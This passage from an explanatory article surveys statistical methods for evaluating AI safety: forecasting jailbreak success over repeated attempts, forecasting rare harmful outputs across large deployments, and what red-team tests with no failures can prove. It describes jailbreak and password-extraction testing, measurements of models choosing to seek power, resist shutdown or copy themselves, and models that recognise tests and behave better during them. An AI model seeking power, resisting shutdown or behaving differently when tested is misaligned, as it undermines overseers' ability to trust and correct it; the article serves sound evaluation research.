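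The usual method is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. One flaw is that ordinary regression assumes the points are independent, but they all come from the same attempts. For a single problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one number of attempts completely determines the estimate at any other.

Regression also assumes that all points are about equally uncertain. If a request has a p of 1% and is tested 100 times, the standard deviation is one percentage point for the estimate of ASR@1 and 48 points for the estimate of ASR@100. A fit that weights them equally wastes most of the information in the more precise estimates.

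The other two faults are that the curve may not follow a power law at all, or may follow one only at numbers of attempts beyond the test. Suppose the share of requests on which the attacker has not succeeded after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.1. The first term is larger at the start, and a straight line on log-log axes through the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.5% of requests will remain after 1,000. The true figure is 5%, because the second term shrinks more slowly and is much larger than the first by then, so the regression overstates the risk in this case.

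Kazdan and colleagues found that regression often predicted success rates above 100%, partly because the version they tested fits a straight line to −log(pass@k) itself. The power law in the best-of-N work can't exceed 100%, so their results are not an entirely fair test of it.

They also criticise a method that some of them used in earlier work on why average success follows a power law. The method sorts the observed success rates into bins and fits a Beta distribution to the bins. This gives too many requests a success rate near zero, so its forecasts are too low at large N. Fitting the beta-binomial distribution to the raw counts avoids the problem.

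The second half of Kazdan and colleagues' proposal is a rule for choosing which request to attempt next. At large N, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the hard requests, and it makes no difference whether an easy one has a p of 25% or 75%. They therefore choose the request with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Once a request has had a success, it gets no more attempts until all the others have had one too.

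Suppose 10,000 attempts are available for 100 requests, of which 99 have a p between 10% and 30% and one has a p of 0.01%. An even split gives the hard request 100 attempts, which will almost certainly all fail. Under the rule, the 99 easy requests take around 540 attempts to succeed once each. That leaves about 9,460 attempts for the hard request, which give it a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

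There is some theory behind the rule. If the evaluator knew every p in advance and wanted the least noisy version of the obvious estimate, the ideal number of attempts at each request would be proportional to

√(p × (1 − p)^(2N − 1)).

A request should get the most attempts when its chance of success per attempt, p, is 1/(2N), where N is the number of attempts in the forecast. At N = 1,000, a request with a p of 0.05% should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with a p of 1%. A request with a p of exactly zero should get none, but the evaluator cannot recognise it. The result covers only the noise in the obvious estimate, not its bias, and Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that something similar holds for the beta-binomial fit.

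They tested the procedure on existing records with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from a programming collection, a mathematics collection and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They forecast success at up to 1,000 attempts per problem, using totals of 10,000 attempts or fewer. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the two older methods for nearly every model, total and target. For some models, the mean squared error was less than a tenth as large, so the typical error was about a third as large.

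Most of this gain probably comes from the fit rather than the allocation. In a simulation with 64 problems of evenly spread difficulty and 256 attempts in total, the typical error for a forecast at N = 1,000 was about 17 percentage points with the binned fit and 0.4 with the beta-binomial fit. Adding the allocation rule reduced the beta-binomial error to 0.2. The simulation favors the beta-binomial fit, because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the allocation.

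They also note that the rule helps little when most requests are hard, because there are few easy requests to take attempts away from. This is usually the case with a well-defended model.

### What the forecasts take for granted

Both methods use a Beta distribution, in which no request has a success probability of exactly zero, so they predict that ASR@N will eventually reach 100%. If a filter blocks some requests every time, the true curve levels off below 100% and the forecast is too high. Kazdan and colleagues simulated a set in which half of the problems had a success probability of 30% per attempt and the other half were impossible. With too few attempts at each problem, the fit could not distinguish impossible problems from hard ones, and it predicted a success rate above the true 50%. Their allocation rule corrected this faster than an even split did. Feng and colleagues suggest adding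 a parameter for the share of unbreakable requests, but a short test can't estimate that share well because it can't reliably distinguish unbreakable requests from hard ones.

A forecast depends partly on the data and partly on the assumed distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) gives limits that hold for any distribution, as long as attempts at each request are independent. In the worked example, an ASR@100 of 40% guarantees only that ASR@1,000 is between 40% and 99.4%. It is 40% if 40% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, and 99.4% if every request has the same p of about 0.5%. For a more robust model with an ASR@100 of 2%, the range is 2% to 18%.

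Knowing the number of successes on each request usually narrows these ranges but rarely reduces them to a single value. Singh and Singh prove that counts from n attempts per request do not, in general, determine the success rate beyond n attempts, however many requests the evaluator adds. Two distributions of p can produce identical counts at n attempts but different success rates at larger numbers of attempts. For a budget of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues recommend making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests, because this gave them the most precise estimate of α. That is good advice if the Beta assumption is right, but such a test has little power to detect that the assumption is wrong.

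Singh and Singh measured this ambiguity using four sets of mathematics and programming records, each with 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated what an evaluator with unlimited problems, but only 16 attempts at each, could conclude about the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The highest and lowest possible shares differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best case and more than 2,600 in the worst. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to about 3% or less in three of the four sets. A moderate increase in attempts per request can therefore narrow the range considerably, though how much depends on the set.

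On one of the sets, the beta-binomial forecast of the unsolved share was too low by a factor of at least 85. One of the 127 problems had a p of 0.13% and all the others were above 20%, a pattern that no Beta distribution fits well. The absolute error was small, since the true unsolved share was only about 0.2%. But lopsided sets also occur in safety tests. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 5, every success came from one of the 14 scenarios.

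It would be surprising if seven of Feng and colleagues' twelve combinations were badly wrong in this way, since nine of the twelve passed their tests of the Beta assumption. One was marginal and two failed, with too many requests having success rates near 0% or 100%. A natural remedy is a more flexible distribution. Tironi and colleagues fit a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, using a statistical criterion to choose the number. They tested it on reasoning benchmarks with 80 recorded attempts per task, predicting the average success rate over all numbers of attempts from 1 to 60. Using ten attempts per task, the mean error was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the obvious method.

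Tironi and colleagues found that the unbiased direct estimate was more accurate than the statistical model once the test had as many attempts as the target, and they recommend using it in that case. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, their 95% confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. A safety forecast from a test of that size should probably come with an interval at least as wide, because the calculation assumes that the family of distributions is right.

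Researchers also disagree about whether the curve is a power law. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) describes a crossover from power-law to exponential behaviour. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent rises steadily with N and that the crossover appears only because a finite test set has a hardest request. Biroli extrapolated from 100 attempts to 10,000 on two small open-weight models. A distribution with fewer extremely hard requests predicted the share of requests still unbroken to within a factor of about 1.2, while SABER's Beta distribution was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. An exponent that rises with N would also help explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low.

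Whatever distribution is used, the forecast predicts how often the judge will flag an answer as harmful. In Biroli's experiments, human reviewers found only 14% of the answers flagged by one automated judge to be harmful, compared with 79% for another judge. False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, and the fit cannot separate them from real weaknesses, so it extrapolates both.

Both methods also require p to stay the same across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that use the results of earlier attempts, and Feng and colleagues assume that every attempt is an independent draw from the same attack, model and judge. The 70% in the worked example is a forecast for someone who repeats the tested attack 1,000 times. It does not cover an attacker who switches to a better method after 50 failures, because the new method has its own α and β, which the test did not measure.

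## Forecasting rare failures across a deployment

SABER and the other beta-binomial methods forecast what happens when someone repeats the same requests many more times. After a model's release, the number of different requests also grows. A developer may test K = 1,000 requests and then receive M = 100,000 from users. Even if both sets come from the same source, the test has about a 1% chance of including a request with a level of risk that only one in 100,000 requests reaches.

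Real gaps between test and deployment size are often much wider. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. The group, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast the riskiest requests in a deployment from a much smaller test. A request here is a single prompt that a user sends, so two wordings of the same question count as two requests.

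### Measuring risk before anything fails

If a tester samples one answer to each of 1,000 requests and the judge flags none, the test doesn't reveal whether the riskiest request fails once in 10,000 answers or once in a trillion. Jones and colleagues therefore use each request's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. This is the per-request success probability p, applied to any behaviour, including those that no attacker is trying to cause.

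They derive three measures of deployment risk from it:

- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the M requests.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of requests whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each request once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_M).

Worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability of any single request, can differ enormously from aggregate risk, the chance that at least one request elicits the behavior. If a million requests each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is 0.0001% and no request comes near the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. The worst-query risk matters most when people can find a bad prompt and reuse it. The aggregate risk is the relevant number when a harm is so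 severe that one occurrence is a catastrophe.

### The Gumbel-tail method

All three measures depend on the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let q(M) be the elicitation probability exceeded by one request in M. A test of 1,000 requests gives a fair estimate of q(100), because about ten of the requests lie above it, but it gives no direct information about q(100,000).

To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score,

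ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit. It is −2.6 for a p of one in a million, −2.2 for one in 10,000 and 0.4 for 50%.

The next step comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. The method assumes that the scores lead to the type called Gumbel. If S(ψ) is the share of requests with a score above ψ, then for high scores log S(ψ) should lie close to a falling straight line:

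log S(ψ) ≈ u − vψ, with v > 0.

The evaluator fits u and v to the ten highest scores in the test. At the score that one request in M exceeds, S is 1/M and its logarithm is −log M. Setting u − vψ equal to −log M and solving for ψ gives

ψ(M) = (log M + u) / v.

The formula printed in the paper subtracts the intercept u where it should add it. Since −log p = e^(−ψ), the forecast for the probability itself is

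−log q(M) = e^(−u/v) × M^(−1/v).

This is a power law, like the one for repeated attempts, but here M is the number of different requests. Each tenfold increase in M shrinks −log q by the same factor.

Suppose the top 1% of requests in a test have elicitation probabilities above one in a million, and the top 0.1% above one in 10,000. Between these points, −log q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold reduction in the top fraction cuts the remaining value by another third, to 6.1, 4.1 and then 2.7. The second column below shows these values as probabilities, and the third gives the aggregate risk if the same line describes the whole distribution.

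| Requests, M | Level that one request in M exceeds | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 73% |

A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 requests would almost certainly find no failures in this model, but a million requests would probably produce one. More than 90% of the aggregate risk comes from requests rarer than one in 1,000, so the forecast depends mainly on the part of the line that the test could not check.

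### How well it predicted

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, which had not yet had the training that makes a model a safe assistant. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, an approach they call the log-normal method.

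The Gumbel-tail forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal forecasts. The Gumbel-tail method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that rate and the 1.7 average describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. An evaluator with a single test can't tell whether a forecast is among that 28%.

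Larger tests helped the Gumbel-tail method much more than the log-normal baseline. Going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline's error only fell from 2.4 to 2.3. With more prompts, the ten highest scores come from further out in the tail, where the Gumbel-tail method's straight line should fit better.

In a safety decision, the dangerous forecasts are those that underestimate risk. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Even a forecast equal to the true q(M), the level that a single request has a one-in-M chance of exceeding, would be too low in about 63% of deployments, because that is the chance that at least one of M requests exceeds it. The Gumbel-tail method's 34% is well below this, so it tends to overestimate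 risk.

The Gumbel-tail method's advantage over the log-normal baseline was largest for behaviour frequency. The researchers forecast how many prompts would exceed thresholds from 10% to 90%, using tests in which essentially none did. The Gumbel-tail method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude. The log-normal method's was between 3.3 and 4.0, and it increased as the tests grew. For aggregate risk, with tests of 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of up to 500,000, the errors were 1.3 and 2.5 orders of magnitude respectively.

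The method can also forecast failures that no user intends. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere, and measured the probability of that option. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability above 50%, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline. When the researchers combined ten questions into one score, the two did about equally well. A model's choice between two options may also differ from its behavior in an open-ended task.

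A forecast can guide how a red team spends its budget. In another experiment, a red team could generate prompts with a cheap model or with one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt. The goal was to find the single most effective prompt on a fixed budget. After small trials of both models, the forecasts identified the better one in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. In one example, the cheap model was the better choice even though the expensive model's prompts were stronger and improved faster as more were generated.

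### Measuring the elicitation probability

For most of these results, Jones and colleagues used a stand-in for harm, which was the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the dangerous information, or one key word within that sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, whereas estimating a small elicitation probability by sampling takes a great many answers. However, the calculation leaves out every other way of conveying the same information.

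A smaller check used answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word anywhere. This required at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or a million per topic. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of 1.5 (0.17 orders of magnitude), while reusing the highest probability from the test was off by a factor of 3. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time. These deployments had at most 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were much closer to 100%, which leaves less room for large errors.

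Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost of sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that complies with harmful requests more often, and then correct for the alteration. If the judge records h(x) = 1 for a harmful answer x and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k answers is

p ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P_model(xᵢ) / P_copy(xᵢ).

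Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the modified copy does so once in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones, while 500 from the copy would contain about 50. The copy is about 1,000 times as likely to produce each of those 50, so each counts as roughly a thousandth of a harmful answer. That gives an estimate for the original of 0.05 harmful answers in 500, or 0.01%. This technique, called importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It requires the model's weights, so outside evaluators can rarely use it on a closed model.

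The judge's false-positive rate limits how small a probability of harmful output anyone can measure. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests in plain wording to five small open-weight models. When Olmo 3 7B answered each request once, 0.3% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, the judge flagged at least one answer for 17.9% of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%. Some of the flagged answers may be false alarms, and an estimated one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a harmful answer is meaningful only if the judge's false-positive rate is even lower.

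A test with one wording per topic also misses much of the variation in a deployment, because wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. In the study, another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, not designed to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst paraphrase. With 100 answers per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of sampled requests in their original wording and to 61% in their worst paraphrase.

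Angell and colleagues also forecast worst-query risk from their estimates without fitting a Gumbel tail. If F(τ) is the share of test requests with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of M new requests has a probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)^M. The forecasts were close to the observed values when 30% of the paraphrases served as the test and 70% as the deployment. But that deployment was little more than twice the size of the test, and the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both. The formula also gives a zero chance of exceeding the highest probability in the test, however large M is. A forecast for a deployment 100 times the size of the test needs an assumption about the tail.

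### When the top ten mislead

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the Gumbel-tail method on eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They used real user prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset and measured the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With tests of 44 prompts, the typical forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the true maximum was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast, although the factor was 5 for the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters and 246 for the one with 27 billion. Tests of 44 prompts are smaller than any that Jones and colleagues used, and an offensive first word is a crude measure of harm.

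Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several sources, including luck in ranking. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale such a score is on average about one in 1,800. The fit therefore overstates how common high scores are, and with ten points the forecast tends to be too high. This probably accounts for some of the overestimates on the Claude models.

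Curvature is another source of error. The forecast is too high if high scores thin out faster than the straight line implies, as they do in a normal distribution, and too low if they thin out more slowly.

The most dangerous error occurs when the test omits a whole kind of request. Suppose one request in 5,000 uses an unusual format that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about 20. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests, and even a perfect straight-line fit to those scores gives no information about the unusual ones.

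An evaluator also cannot correct the forecasts by a fixed factor. On a similar offensive-word score for the smallest Qwen3 model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, although the deployment was ten times the size of the test in both cases.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tune it so that a line through the top scores of a small random subset of prompts predicts the top scores of a larger subset. On the toxic prompts, a version of the fine-tuning designed to change the model as little as possible cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. Their first attempt had reduced the error further, but the resulting models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Training against a risk score can also lower the score without making the model safer, so an evaluator would need to check safety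 separately. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and neither they nor Angell and colleagues tested a frontier model.

All the forecasts on Claude models assumed that test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution and that users did not adapt to the model's answers. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a case where the distributions differed. They told a small model to keep a password secret and scored prompts that tried to extract it. When test and deployment prompts came from the same mixture, forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 60. When the test contained only the mildest kind of prompt and deployment contained only the other kinds, forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 5,000 and were too low in 67 of 70 cases.

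Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using real user requests. The developer could then track the highest elicitation probability and act before it reached a dangerous level. This would reduce the mismatch between test and use, but it only works where the developer can see those requests, which rules out copies of an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

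## What a test with no failures shows

When every attack in a test fails, SABER and the other count-based methods have nothing to fit. The value of finding no harmful outputs depends on how many independent trials the test contained and whether it would have caught a failure if there had been one.

### The rule of three

Suppose a test consists of T independent trials, each with the same probability p of a failure. All T come back clean with probability (1 − p)^T. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

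(1 − p)^T = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/T) ≈ 3/T.

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and log(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

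If a model has no failures on AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. With no failures on 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a test of that size would find no failures at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

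The upper bound isn't an estimate of the failure rate either. Suppose model A has no failures in 100 trials and model B has two in 1,000. The upper bounds are 3.0% and 0.63%. A's is higher only because its test was smaller, but a reader who took the bounds for estimates would conclude that A fails almost five times as often as B. Drug regulators have met the same problem. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, using the rule to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials can make them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound in later decisions to be conservative can backfire.

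T also has to count the same unit that the bound describes. Suppose a model solves none of 40 hacking challenges in 30 attempts each. The 1,200 attempts cover only 40 challenges, so the bound on the share of such challenges that the model could solve within 30 attempts is 7.2%, not 0.25%. Published zeros count different units. In the reports that *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines, an OpenAI result comes from repeated runs of one task, an Anthropic result counts tasks with 30 attempts each, and a Google report covers challenges with 5 to 30 attempts each. A reported 0% with no denominator is even harder to interpret, because it could be four failures in 1,000 rounded to the nearest whole percentage.

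### How often an unsafe model passes

The same equation also gives the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a test finds no failures even though the true failure rate is above the tolerated one. The preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this probability for several test sizes.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
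|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

If a model fails once in 1,000 prompts, a 520-prompt test such as AdvBench will find no failures 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight public test suites Kaur examined contains. If the model fails on 1% of prompts, 299 are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. At that rate, AdvBench would find no failures in only about one in 200 tests.

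### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

Every clean test gives an upper bound, even a test with ten prompts, whose bound is 26%. Whether the result is evidence of safety is a separate question, which Kaur answers by comparing two hypotheses. One is that the model has an unacceptable failure rate, p_u, and the other is that it has a lower, acceptable rate, p_s. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

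Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n.

The new odds that the model is unacceptable are the old odds multiplied by Λ. If Λ is 1, the result is not evidence either way. The smaller Λ is, the stronger the evidence for the lower rate.

Failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% differ by the 50% reduction that Kaur describes as the most common claim in safety reports. For these rates, a clean run on 520 prompts has a Λ of 0.77. If the two rates were equally likely beforehand, the chance of the higher one falls only from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same clean run has a Λ of 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%.

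To push Λ down to a chosen threshold τ, an evaluator needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s).

Kaur derives the threshold τ from how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds before the test are O, τ is 1/(L × O). A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad, and starts from even odds, needs a τ of 0.01. The claims table gives the number of independent prompts for each kind of claim, with the acceptable rate always half the unacceptable one.

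| Claim after a clean test | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below a stated bound | any number | any number | any number | any number |
| Odds shift towards safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification is under 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

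The column headings are better read as failure rates that the evaluator wants to rule out than as rates that harm categories "have", as Kaur puts it, because nobody knows the rate before the test. AdvBench is large enough for a tenfold shift in the first column, which Kaur calls stronger than anything current system cards assert. But that shift is away from a 1% failure rate and towards 0.5%, and a 0.5% rate would still be alarming for a serious harm.

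The required number of prompts grows in proportion to 1/p, so for any limit on the size of a test there is a rate below which a clean result can't reach the threshold. With at most N_max prompts and an acceptable rate r times the unacceptable one, the boundary is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / [N_max × (1 − r)].

For 100,000 prompts, an r of one half and a modest twofold shift, p_min is about 0.0014%, or one failure in 72,000. Kaur argues that for failure rates below p_min, developers and regulators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. A benchmark of feasible size is enough for higher rates, and the evaluator can calculate that size in advance.

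The boundary depends on the number of prompts and on the judge. Jones and colleagues used 100,000 prompts per topic, but a test could use more, and ten times as many would lower the boundary tenfold if the prompts were independent. A judge that also flags borderline answers will record a higher failure rate, which a test of a given size can detect more easily, though the result is then partly about borderline answers. The boundary applies to counts of failures, not to forecasts from non-zero probabilities. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm falls below it, since the rates for such harms are disputed and largely unmeasured.

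### When a clean sheet outweighs a failure

It is natural to think that one failure always counts for more than any number of clean answers. Kaur shows that this depends on the rate in question. For one failure in n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

Suppose the acceptable failure rate in the 520-prompt test is half the unacceptable one. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, finding no failures multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, and finding exactly one multiplies them by 1.54, so one failure is stronger evidence than none. If the unacceptable rate is 0.2%, the factors are 0.59 and 1.19, and finding no failures is the stronger evidence. The two results are equally strong at about 0.13%. This rate is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so with a larger test, a result of no failures is worth citing for rarer failures.

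Kaur's main example, that a test with no failures provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a failure at a rate of 1%, needs more care. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is fewer than expected and is itself evidence for the lower rate. In this test, a single failure counts against the model only if the unacceptable rate is below about 0.27%. It counts against the model less strongly than no failures would have counted in its favour only in the narrow range from 0.13% to 0.27%.

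All this concerns how often a model fails. One reproduced failure is close to decisive evidence that the model can produce a certain output at all. If the finding has a 5% chance of being a false positive, it multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 20, while a clean test for a very rare output leaves those odds almost unchanged.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes far more prompts than putting an upper bound on one model's rate. An evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. That is roughly twelve times the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of falsely certifying a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%. AdvBench would detect the same fall only 23% of the time. An AdvBench run with no failures can therefore be good evidence that a new model's failure rate is not 1%, without showing that the model is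 safer than the old one.

### Prompts that come in families

These calculations treat every prompt as an independent trial, but test authors often write whole families of near-copies from a few templates. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of prompts by DEFF gives an effective sample size. At a ρ of 0, every prompt counts in full, and at a ρ of 1, each family counts as one prompt.

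Even a weak correlation can double or triple the bound. Suppose the 520 prompts come in 52 families of ten, with a ρ of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9, the effective sample size is 274, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1.1% instead of 0.57%. If the families had 25 prompts each, the design effect would be 3.4 and the bound about 1.9%.

Kaur treats this calculation as a first approximation, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing no failures. The beta-binomial distribution can be used to calculate that probability directly, and for families of ten it gives a bound of 0.82%. With either method, the evaluator has to get ρ from other data, such as tests of earlier models, because a test with no failures contains no information about how results vary within and between families.

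Repeated answers to one prompt also form a family. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2% (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers. So the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience, is unknown.

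Prompts can be independent without being representative. Without some further assumption, a test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check.

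### Could the test have found anything?

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical trials, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long when a trial reports no side effects. The rule of three deals only with the number of patients.

To bring in the first question, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with two properties of the testing procedure. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure breaks an unacceptable model and q₀ the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If it breaks neither in n independent runs, the likelihood ratio is

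Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n.

The gap between q₁ and q₀, which Kaur calls discrimination, is what matters. The following examples are adapted from Kaur's and don't describe any real procedure.

| Chance of breaking an unacceptable model | Chance of breaking an acceptable model | Runs without success | Odds shift towards safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | factor of 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | factor of 7.6 |
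| 90% | 90% | any number | none |

In the last row, a red team succeeds against nine out of ten models whether they are acceptable or not, so a failed attack on a new model gives no evidence about which kind it is. In the first row, one failed attack gives as much evidence as a clean run on about 4,400 benchmark prompts when the benchmark has to distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. An attack success rate only measures how often an attack works, so it can't distinguish the first row from the last.

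Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous property. If the red team can't make that model fail, its lack of success against another model is little evidence that the other model lacks the property. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them.

A few runs on a positive control do not establish a high q₁. If a red team breaks the control in five out of five runs, the rule-of-three calculation, applied to the missed detections, supports only the claim that q₁ is above 55%. With a q₀ of 10%, one later unsuccessful run then shifts the odds by a factor of two, not nine. The control may also be easier to break than the model under test, especially if that model can recognise a test and behave better during it. Either problem will make the evaluator overestimate the value of a clean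 result. q₀ is even harder to estimate, because that requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ instead, which is cautious because it makes the calculated evidence weaker.

When red teamers learn as they go, n is the number of whole campaigns. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has carried out one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour is to count each prompt as a trial.

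Few evaluators could afford to run enough campaigns for a strong bound. After one unsuccessful campaign, the exact version of the rule gives an upper limit of 95% on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed. Five unsuccessful campaigns lower the limit to 45%, and it takes 59 to reach 5%. With only a few campaigns, nearly all the evidence has to come from the test's discrimination.

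### What to report

Kaur proposes a reporting template, which developers would fill in once for each model and harm category. Its main entries are:

- the harm category, the threat it stands for and the testing procedure
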